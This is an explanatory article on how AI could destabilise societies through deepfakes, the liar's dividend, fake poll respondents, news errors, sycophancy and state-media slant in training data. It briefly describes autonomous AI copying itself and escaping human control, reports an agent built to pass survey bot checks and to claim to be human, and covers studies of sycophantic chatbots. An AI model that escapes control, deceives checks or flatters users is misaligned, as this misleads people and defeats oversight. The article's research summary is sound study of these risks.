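# Social-destabilisation risks from advanced AI: loss of shared reality, mass manipulation and inequality

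## What the claim says and where it came from

Social-destabilisation risks from advanced artificial intelligence are large harms that AI could do to societies while every AI system stays under human control. The usual fears are that people will no longer share an understanding of the facts, that manipulating whole populations will become cheap, and that large inequalities will become irreversible. Researchers disagree about how much of this has already happened, and more sharply about whether it could ever be catastrophic.

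A prominent statement of the worry appears in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a short consensus paper that circulated as a preprint in 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern machine learning, as well as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They write that increasingly advanced AI, if not carefully designed and deployed, threatens to amplify social injustice, erode social stability and "weaken our shared understanding of reality". They add that AI could entrench or worsen global inequality, especially if a few powerful people or organisations control it, and they warn of constant surveillance, wars fought by machines and "customized mass manipulation".

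The whole passage is three sentences long, with one cluster of six references. The paper then discusses autonomous AI, meaning systems that pursue goals and act in the world on their own, at much greater length. It describes how training can leave a system with goals its developers never intended, how such a system might win people's trust, acquire money or copy itself across servers, and how competition might push companies and armies to stop checking its decisions. The end point it describes is loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests.

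The paper gives the social harms no such treatment. It does not explain how AI would weaken a shared understanding of reality, between whom inequality would grow, or how bad things would have to get to count as "extreme". In their abstract, the authors call loss of control "irreversible" but do not apply that word to the "large-scale social harms" listed beside it. This brevity is reasonable in a paper written to propose research and regulation, but citing the paper as evidence that AI will destabilise societies means relying on an assertion.

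Bengio has since helped to fill the gap. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another author of the *Science* paper, joined Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues in writing *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026. The draft defines the danger as one to "collective self-determination", a society's capacity to form shared judgements about common problems and to act on them through accountable institutions. It describes government as a loop in which citizens send in votes, petitions and complaints, and institutions turn these into decisions, then explain the decisions well enough for citizens to contest them.

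AI could break the loop without any person or AI system doing anything wrong. Suppose a public consultation accepts comments only from verified citizens, and most of them let AI write the comment. Officials used to read a fluent, well-argued letter as a sign that somebody cared enough to work on it, but such a letter is now very weak evidence of that. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven failures of this kind, from AI that hardens its users' existing opinions to the concentration of economic and political power. They hold that some of these would persist however well developers aligned their systems to do what people intended.

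### Earlier versions of the idea

Scholars of large-scale risk counted social breakdown among the dangers long before chatbots. For *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Cirkovic gathered 25 experts to write about the gravest dangers of the century, including totalitarianism and social collapse alongside nuclear war, biological weapons and artificial intelligence. These were separate entries, however, and such a list doesn't show how one danger might contribute to another.

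The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the term "existential risk factor" in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and calls anything that lowers that probability a "security factor". Smoking is comparable in that it is not a disease but raises the odds of several. The standard example of an existential risk factor is a war between great powers, which need not end humanity but could drive the countries involved to build or use weapons that might.

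Another line of work started in the same year from the practical business of handling emergencies. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute in London, wrote about "epistemic security". A society has it when it reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. Their workshops on invented crises left them with four concerns:

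- Hostile or merely careless people can interfere with public decisions more easily than before.
- Information is so abundant that essential messages miss the people who need them.
- Closed communities form quickly and reject whatever contradicts them.
- It has become harder to judge whether a given source deserves trust.

None of the four requires AI, which is worth remembering when later writers put the same symptoms down to it.

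AI plays a larger part in the follow-up, a new round of scenarios that Seger ran for the British think tank Demos and described in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026). In one scenario, hostile states spend months exaggerating real weaknesses in British banks. Small but genuine thefts from accounts then come to light and look like proof of a cover-up. Deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio) of trusted financial figures spread the alarm, and customers rush to withdraw money, which overloads banking systems. When one bank asks the Treasury for emergency support, the public takes it as confirmation that everything is collapsing. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) retells this scenario for a general audience.

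*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applied Ord's concept to AI that already existed. It proposes that some documented effects of AI raise the probability of catastrophes from other known sources, even if nobody ever builds artificial general intelligence (AI with at least human-level ability in all areas). In one pathway it describes, search engines and social media earn money from advertising, so their owners tune the underlying AI to hold attention. Emotionally charged material holds attention best, so the public grows more polarised and less well informed, and elected politicians then find it harder to compromise. Such a society responds worse to a pandemic or to climate change, where the outcome depends on what millions of people agree to do.

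In their other route, AI shifts the balance of power between rival states, between states and technology companies, and between states and their own citizens. An arms race over AI could make nuclear war more likely and tempt developers to skimp on safety, while automated surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call all this a hypothesis and put no numbers on any link in the chain. They also set aside the ways AI could reduce existential risk, and say that working out the net effect is not their aim. This is a large omission, because it leaves no way to judge, for example, whether the benefit of AI that sped up vaccine development would outweigh the harm of AI that spread rumours about vaccines.

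A year later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) supplied most of the detail that the *Science* passage lacks. It is one of the six works that Bengio and colleagues cite in that passage. The paper starts with deliberate misuse. Propagandists could use AI to converse with millions of people at once and write a different false message for each. They could also reach people through chatbots that those people regard as friends. If nobody knows whom to trust, people may retreat into ideological enclaves, which would "erode consensus reality" and with it the ability to cooperate. The paper adds that humanity would then find it harder even to discuss the dangers of AI, which makes the harm a risk factor in Ord's sense.

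Hendrycks and colleagues warn that efforts to prevent the misuse of AI could themselves concentrate power. Governments afraid of misuse might watch everyone closely and keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. Whoever controlled it could then suppress dissent without needing millions of willing officials. Past dictatorships have often been vulnerable when the dictator died, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could help a regime survive that transition. They recommend looking for a balance between access wide enough to allow a flood of falsehoods and access narrow enough to allow tyranny, but they don't claim to have found one. They say that they set out to ask what could go wrong and that some of the outcomes they describe are incompatible with each other. They don't rank these outcomes by likelihood.

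These early works discuss economic inequality less than they discuss lies and surveillance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write about who has power over whom and hardly mention wages or wealth. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if only a few people control AI, economic and power inequality could become the worst in history, but their pages on concentrated power deal mainly with political control.

### Persuasion and manipulation

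People use "persuasion" and "manipulation" loosely, and much of the evidence is hard to interpret unless the two are defined. Persuasion is changing someone's attitude, belief or action through communication, whether honest or dishonest. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind researchers, adds that the target must be able, at least in theory, to resist, which separates persuasion from coercion. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making.

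Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. Deception, which means planting a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but a guilt trip can also manipulate someone without leaving them with a false belief.

Honest and manipulative influence are hard to separate because they can occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise and also shames the client's body. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the deeper problem that defining manipulation as "bypassing rationality" includes some influence that isn't manipulative and leaves out some that is. For instance, people accept most of what others tell them without conscious reasoning, but ordinary testimony is hardly manipulation. The definition works well enough for clear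 cases but will not settle the others.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, because it fails to respect the target's capacity to reason. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the target worse off. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

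Akbulut and colleagues measure whether people's beliefs or behaviour changed. They call this "persuasive efficacy" because honest and manipulative cues may both have contributed to the change. A large shift in opinion is therefore not, by itself, evidence of manipulation, in their study or in others. Honest persuasion can also have bad results, since a perfectly rational argument can mislead someone who lacks a crucial fact.

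### What would make a social harm catastrophic

Definitions of a global catastrophe differ in how much harm they require, and of what kind. Baum (2009), reviewing the book by Bostrom and Cirkovic, reports their threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The top grade in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, a scale for rating AI risks, begins at one million deaths, but it also covers a "global breakdown of truth and trust" or authoritarian lock-in, even if nobody dies. A worldwide collapse of confidence in the news would therefore be catastrophic by definition on the MIT scale, but would meet the older threshold only if it were shown to cause deaths or financial damage of that size.

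An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to the summary of Ord in *What is existential security*, the latter includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia. Philosophers still argue over the details. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether to judge such an event by how history turns out or by humanity's prospects at the time. A tyranny that looked permanent but fell after three centuries could count as an existential catastrophe by the second standard but not by the first.

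With these terms in hand, there are three different things someone might mean by calling a social harm catastrophic.

The harm may be *vast in itself*. Mass violence after a breakdown of public trust would qualify if it killed enough people, and so would a deep enough economic collapse. This argument depends on scale, so anyone who makes it should state how large the harm must be to qualify.

The harm may *raise the chance of another disaster*, as a risk factor does. Two quantities then matter: how much AI adds to the probability of the social harm, and how much the social harm adds to the probability of the disaster. If AI affects the disaster only through that harm, the added risk is the product of the two. Write *F* for the social harm and *C* for the disaster:

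$$\Delta P(C) = \Delta P(F) \times [P(C \mid F) - P(C \mid \text{not } F)]$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, if AI raised the chance of a severe breakdown of trust from 20% to 30%, and such a breakdown raised the chance of a badly mishandled pandemic from 5% to 8%, AI would add 0.10 × 0.03, or 0.3 percentage points, to the chance of that pandemic. That is a lot for a disaster that could kill millions, but it would be zero if either factor were zero. Evidence that AI damages trust supports only the first factor. More elaborate versions of the argument involve many interacting harms. They include Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken a society until a further shock breaks it, and the related "polycrisis" model of Bales (2025).

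Alternatively, the harm may *become permanent*. Humanity has recovered from terrible regimes and terrible inequality before, so the argument has to show why the usual ways out, such as revolt, reform, defeat in war or the death of a ruler, would all fail. Surveillance that kept one regime in power permanently would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense even if it killed relatively few people.

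### Three grades of evidence

Bengio and colleagues write that some harms, such as misinformation, are "already evident today". Elsewhere they write that researchers have so far encountered certain failures of AI systems "only in theory or lab experiments". Separating theory from experiment gives three grades: harms already evident, failures seen in lab experiments, and failures known only in theory.

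Researchers have *seen some things in the world*, meaning that someone documented an event or measured a trend outside the laboratory. This evidence is usually weakest at showing the cause. For example, trust in institutions can fall for many reasons, and AI may arrive at the same time as other causes.

Researchers have shown other effects *in experiments*, by comparing people who interacted with an AI system with similar people who did not. This shows cause much more clearly, but leaves open whether the effect holds outside the study. Experiments on manipulation are also limited because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers cannot ethically inflict serious harm on participants to see whether the manipulation works.

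The remaining claims are *argued only*, meaning that they rest on reasoning, scenarios or expert opinion. Some of these arguments are very good. Claims that a condition will be permanent may never have better support than this, because no one can observe that something will last forever.

A single story can mix all three, so each step needs its own grade. The rumour-driven run in Seger's banking scenario has a precedent. In 2019, false WhatsApp messages led customers of Metro Bank, a British lender, to withdraw their money although the bank was solvent. Fraudsters have already used deepfakes of trusted financial figures to steal savings. The claim that a hostile state could combine these methods to bring down a country's banking system is still an argument.

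## Fabricated evidence and doubt about genuine evidence

A recording is strong evidence of an event only if it would probably not exist otherwise. For most of the last century, faking a convincing film of a minister taking a bribe meant hiring actors, building a set and keeping everyone quiet. Hardly anyone could do that, so people treated film as close to proof. Generative AI has removed most of the expense. For *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues generated 2,420 fake clips of people giving speeches and interviews, and the fastest model they ran themselves needed about three minutes per clip on a single processor. Faking a bundle of leaked emails takes even less time, and a forger can make fifty versions and keep the best.

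Cheap forgery makes genuine recordings less convincing too, because anyone who sees a video now has to ask how often such a video would turn up anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. Write *E* for the event and *V* for the appearance of a video:

$$P(E \mid V) = \frac{P(V \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(V \mid E)\,P(E) + P(V \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)}$$

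Suppose, purely for illustration, that an event has a 20% prior probability and that a video of it appears 80% of the time if it happened. If a false video appears 1% of the time when the event did not happen, seeing a video raises belief in the event to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.008), or about 95%. If a false video appears 40% of the time, belief rises only to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or about 33%. If a false video appears 80% of the time, the video is worthless as evidence and belief stays at 20%.

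People can misjudge the rate of fakes in either direction, and each error causes a different harm. A viewer who still assumes a 1% rate when the true rate is 40% will be 95% sure of something that warrants only 33% confidence, and so will often believe fakes. A viewer who has heard that fakes are everywhere, and assumes 40% when the true rate is 1%, will dismiss genuine evidence. When fakes are common, even someone who judges the rate correctly will remain unsure about an event that a camera really did record.

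### How well people and software spot fakes

Viewers could regain some certainty by looking closely at the video itself. In a study by Shykula and colleagues, people identified 52.6% of the fake clips and 76.0% of the real ones. People had caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two older collections of deepfakes.

Viewers judged genuine clips to be real 76.0% of the time and fakes 47.4% of the time, a ratio of 1.6. In the example, if 40% of non-events produce a false video, a video that looks real to the viewer raises belief from 33% to only about 45%. But the clips were silent and lasted five seconds, and a longer one with sound would give viewers more to judge by. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people seem to detect fakes that combine video, audio and text more easily than fake text or audio alone. Cloned voices are especially hard to detect. In one study the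 report cites, people mistook them for the real speaker 80% of the time.

Results vary widely with the choice of fakes. *Is this real?*, a paper on deepfake detection by people and machines, lists earlier video studies with accuracies from 58% to 89%. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult images, and 165 users were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 clips to 87 people without professional experience in AI or video. Average accuracy was 60%, but it fell to 43% for clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from a text description alone. Designers had generated several candidates for each AI clip and kept the best, as a competent forger would, which makes the test harder than one using a random sample of AI video.

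Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that participants were generally biased towards assuming that clips were synthetic, but their averages don't support this. Participants called 36% of real clips and about 57% of AI clips "AI-generated", or slightly less than half of all clips. The bias does seem to exist for natural scenery, where participants recognised only 48% of the real footage as real.

Detection software performs poorly on the new clips. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors, scoring each by the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on an older set of deepfakes, but between 44% and 70% on the new clips. The detector that had been best fell from 94.3% to 49.8%. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, whereas the new clips are entirely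 synthetic. Retraining might therefore recover much of the loss, at least until the next generator comes out.

Pooling judgements from people and detectors may work better than relying on either alone. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies a Reddit forum whose members examine suspect media together. It cites earlier work by Groh and colleagues in which people and detectors made different mistakes, so crowds who could see a detector's verdict did better. But pooling judgements takes time, and most people who scroll past a video will not ask a forum about it.

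### The liar's dividend

The law professors Chesney and Citron, in *Deep Fakes* (2019), pointed out that a guilty person can benefit from deepfakes without making one. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, anyone caught on a genuine recording can call it fake, and at least some people will find the claim plausible. They named this advantage the "liar's dividend". It grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so campaigns to educate people about fakes can help liars.

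*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) collects cases of both harms. Deepfakes discouraged people from voting in an Indian election, and a fabricated picture showed a bombing at the Pentagon that never took place. Politicians have also dismissed evidence as fake. Spain's foreign minister called images of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 "fake photos" and said he had seen some dating back to 2012, which invited people to doubt the rest. Syria's president Bashar al-Assad responded to an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup in 2019.

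The Spanish and Syrian denials predate usable deepfakes. They show that politicians thought the tactic worth trying, but they don't show whether it worked or whether AI has made it more effective.

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant either read a report or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or one of two statements claiming that the story was false. One statement stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, while the other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. The researchers had written both statements and told participants so afterwards.

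Across the studies, both lies raised support for the politician after written reports, the appeal to uncertainty by 0.17 standard deviations and the appeal to supporters by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and political psychologists consider 0.2 a medium effect.) In the first experiment, 44% of people who heard no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who heard a lie. The appeal to supporters raised support even among members of the opposing party, by 0.17 standard deviations.

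When the evidence was on video, lying about it produced no significant gain in support in three of the four tests. The exception was the appeal to supporters in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021. This fits Chesney and Citron's prediction, but the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was strong, and recruited participants through a different survey company. The data cannot separate these explanations.

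It is also unclear whether the written lies worked because the public worries about fakes. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention fake news. The claim outperformed the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but the plain denial by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. If politicians gain about as much from a plain denial as from claiming misinformation, then much of the liar's dividend would exist without public worry about fakes.

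Hearing one such lie also did not lower trust in the media compared with hearing no response. The results for belief in the scandal itself were mixed, but belief fell from 44% to about 35% on the clearest question, which asked whether the politician had really said the words.

The result for video is reassuring, but it is the one most likely to be out of date. Schiff and colleagues expected video to remain credible because people think it is hard to fake. Their last video experiment was in 2022, and people who have since seen what current generators can do may no longer think video is hard to fake.

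### AI respondents in opinion polls

Societies rely on recordings to establish what happened and on polls to learn what their members think. Many polls now recruit people online and pay them a small sum per survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to take such surveys. It answered as a person with an assigned age, income, education and party, kept a record of its earlier answers, and imitated human typing, including typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to screen out careless people and simple bots. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was an AI, it typed 17 every time.

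With one extra instruction to favour the Republicans, the fake respondent chose their candidate for 2028 in 97.3% of runs, up from 38.3%, while still reporting whatever party affiliation it had started with. Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had about 1,600 respondents on average. Adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents to a poll would have changed which candidate was ahead. Polls that contact people at random by telephone or post are probably immune.

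This evidence shows what AI agents can do, but not how many are answering online surveys. The best count so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and found that several also flagged humans. The five tests that worked flagged only 2.4% of these people. On seven online platforms, the same five tests flagged between 6% of respondents (at Prolific) and 41% (at Amazon's Mechanical Turk). Some of those respondents may have been humans who pasted in text or looked up answers.

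A study funded by Prolific found even less, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Most of the flagged answers were so poor that they looked like old-fashioned bots. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. But Zhang and colleagues used their own tests and also found Prolific close to the human baseline, so for now the better platforms seem to supply mostly human respondents.

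People who answer with an AI's help are harder to count. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. These participants were presumably real people, but they may not have written their answers themselves.

Zhang and colleagues are fairly confident that few sophisticated agents went undetected. Six agents built by experts who had not seen the tests all failed them. One agent, whose designer knew every test, escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. That loss is a good reason to doubt that people would use such agents for profit, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they would use them for political sabotage. At that price, the 52 fake respondents at the top of Westwood's range would cost about $324, which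 is too little to be a real obstacle. The saboteur would still face real obstacles in learning the tests, opening the accounts and getting the survey company to invite them.

### The case that cheap fakes change little

Sceptics argue that demand limits the influence of misinformation, not the cost of producing it, since writing a lie has always been free. According to the research that Schiff and colleagues summarise, false news is a small part of what people read, and its readers are largely strong partisans who already agree with it. People also discount sources they consider biased. A new fake still has to reach an audience and compete with everything else people see and hear, including reports from outlets they trust.

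Forged evidence also predates AI. Four days before the British general election of 1924, the *Daily Mail* published the Zinoviev letter, which was supposedly a Soviet instruction to British communists but was almost certainly a forgery. A single typed letter reached a large audience because a widely read newspaper wanted to print it.

Much of the evidence so far favours the sceptics. Politicians dismissed genuine images before deepfakes were practical, falsely calling evidence fake works best against written reports, and a plain denial does nearly as well. Bayes' rule also supports the sceptics' point about trusted sources, because a reader's confidence in a video should depend on how often that particular source shows false ones. If a careful newspaper publishes a false video for only 1% of the events that did not happen, its readers can still be 95% sure that the event in the earlier example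 happened, even if the rate on the open internet is 40%. Besides examining the video itself, the newspaper's reporters can ring witnesses, compare landmarks or ask for the original file.

That defence requires people to trust a careful source, and many do not. Among Schiff and colleagues' participants who heard no response from the politician, between 23% and 33% said they trusted the media. The 40% rate still applies to readers who trust no source.

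The argument from demand also concerns mass audiences, and some fakes don't need one. A few dozen false survey responses work because nobody notices them. A cloned voice on the telephone only has to convince one bank clerk, and a forged recording in court only one judge. The sceptics are probably right that large numbers of fake videos will not by themselves persuade a nation of something it was not inclined to believe, but they say less about institutions that rely on records and have no time to investigate each one.

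### Provenance and labels

If people can't reliably spot a fake by looking at it, the alternative is to record where a file came from. AI developers can mark AI-generated files by attaching a note (metadata) or hiding a pattern in the pixels, sound or choice of words (a watermark) that software can later detect. Camera makers and publishers can sign genuine material. The best-known standard for this, C2PA, attaches a cryptographically signed history of how a file was made and who edited it.

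Each method has a weakness. A screenshot discards metadata, and heavy editing can damage a watermark. A forger who runs an open model on their own computer can often leave the watermark out. Chesney and Citron also considered an "alibi service" that would record a person's whole life so that the person could disprove any fake, but this would destroy the user's privacy.

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, companies that supply generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable form. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes, or to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the result is artificial. The text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking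 their output, according to *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2*. Nobody has to label material generated before August, and satire and art need only a discreet notice.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* (2026) reports that the code's drafters accepted that no single marking technique is good enough, so companies that sign must combine at least two where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark. They must also offer tools that let outsiders check a file.

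How much this could help depends on how many fakes are labelled. In the earlier example, 40% of non-events produce a false video. If half of those videos were labelled, an unlabelled fake would appear for 20% of non-events, and seeing an unlabelled video would justify 50% belief that the event happened, instead of 33%. If nine in ten were labelled, the figure would be 83%. But people who overestimate how many fakes are labelled may trust unlabelled ones too much. Law-abiding companies and users will label theirs, so unlabelled fakes will come disproportionately from people who mean to deceive.

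Adding digital signatures to genuine material can cast doubt on genuine material that lacks them. If viewers come to expect a signature, they may distrust a bystander's video of a massacre merely because the phone was too old to add one.

Some experimental evidence suggests that caution spreads to true content. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warning people about deepfakes led them to doubt genuine political videos without making them better at spotting fakes. Training people in what to look for worked better in at least one experiment, which used artificial faces from an older generator. A label applies to a particular file, so it may damage trust in other content less than a general warning does. It is not yet known whether the European labels have this advantage, because the duties only took full effect in December 2026.

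## AI assistants as a source of what people believe

Most people rely on someone else's account of recordings and polls instead of examining them themselves, and a growing number get that account from AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini). Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same page for every reader, an assistant writes a new answer for each user, who never sees what other people get. Yet a handful of companies supply nearly all of the answers.

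According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% in 2025. The figure is 17% among 18- to 24-year-olds. Only 1% call a chatbot their main source of news. These figures come from the institute's annual survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Growth is concentrated in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and Eastern Europe, and Press Gazette reports no rise in Britain or the United States.

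These figures leave out the AI summaries that now appear above many search results, and people often pick up political information without thinking of it as news. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) found that 13% of eligible British voters had asked a chatbot about something relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election.

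Many people who use AI chatbots for news check what they read. In the survey covered by The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news and 4% say they often click through to the original source. That is a little under half of the users, though people may overstate how often they click through. The article mistakenly reports the 4% as a share of users rather than of all respondents.

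### Errors of fact

The largest test of how accurately assistants report the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common fault was poor sourcing, in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, which the EBU attributes largely to its sourcing.

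The 45% figure includes answers with missing or mistaken attributions, so it doesn't show that 45% of the answers were false. Such errors make an answer harder to check but need not leave the reader with a false belief. The graders also worked for organisations that compete with assistants for an audience. The EBU had already seen some improvement since an earlier BBC study, and the test is now more than a year old, with much stronger models released since.

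An AI assistant that makes mistakes can still leave people better informed. In experiments with about 3,000 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that researching political questions with AI made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as an ordinary web search did. In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page takes this as a sign that AI could make citizens harder to manipulate.

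Scattered errors also do limited damage to a society's shared understanding of reality. If an assistant gives one user the wrong date for a treaty and another the wrong name for a minister, the mistakes do not reinforce each other. Errors do more damage when they all favour the same view, or when each favours what the user already thinks.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly because developers train models on human ratings, and people rate agreeable answers highly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. They chose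 only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues explained in an earlier version of the paper that the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. Strangers on Reddit are probably blunter than friends, so the gap between an assistant and the friend someone would otherwise have called may be smaller than 49%.

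Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do. After eight exchanges, its users rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the other group, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery. Because every participant used a chatbot, the experiment measures the effect of adding flattery to AI advice but can't show whether AI advice is worse than none.

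Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Chatbots instructed to be sycophantic made some participants' attitudes more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), who summarise the study in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report that ordinary models had no such effect.

Sycophancy can mislead people who reason perfectly well. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who has seen some evidence, *d*₀, and tells a chatbot which explanation seems right. A neutral chatbot would reply with a fresh example from the real world. A sycophantic one replies with an example, *d*₁, chosen to fit the user's guess. If the user treats it as independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule, then for every possible explanation *h*,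 averaged over many such users:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = P(h \mid d_0)$$

The group as a whole learns nothing, although each member becomes more certain. Suppose everyone in a village thinks there is a 60% chance that a factory poisoned the river and a 40% chance that a farm did. Each villager suggests one of the two causes to a chatbot, and 60 in every 100 suggest the factory. After the chatbot has agreed with them enough times, those 60 are almost sure it was the factory and the other 40 are almost sure it was the farm. The average estimate for the factory is still 60%, but the villagers no longer agree about the odds.

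Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a game in which 557 people had to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will think the guess is right. Of those who played with an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sets of even numbers. The unmodified model also raised participants' confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm every guess. *Invisible Saboteurs (2025)* similarly found that novices working on problems corrected more of their mistaken beliefs with a less sycophantic chatbot than with a more sycophantic one.

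### Slant from the training data

Language models are trained mostly on text from the web, and some of that text exists because a government wanted people to read it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how such text influences models in six studies, five of them about China.

The researchers began with a public collection of web text that developers use to train AI models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models had evidently been trained on such material too. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, they completed it correctly 3%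 to 10% of the time.

Waight and colleagues tested whether this exposure changes a model's answers by giving extra training to Llama 2, a model that anyone can download and modify. After it was trained on only 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but a version trained on ten times as many articles called it a democracy. Training on other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but by less, so the language alone does not explain the effect.

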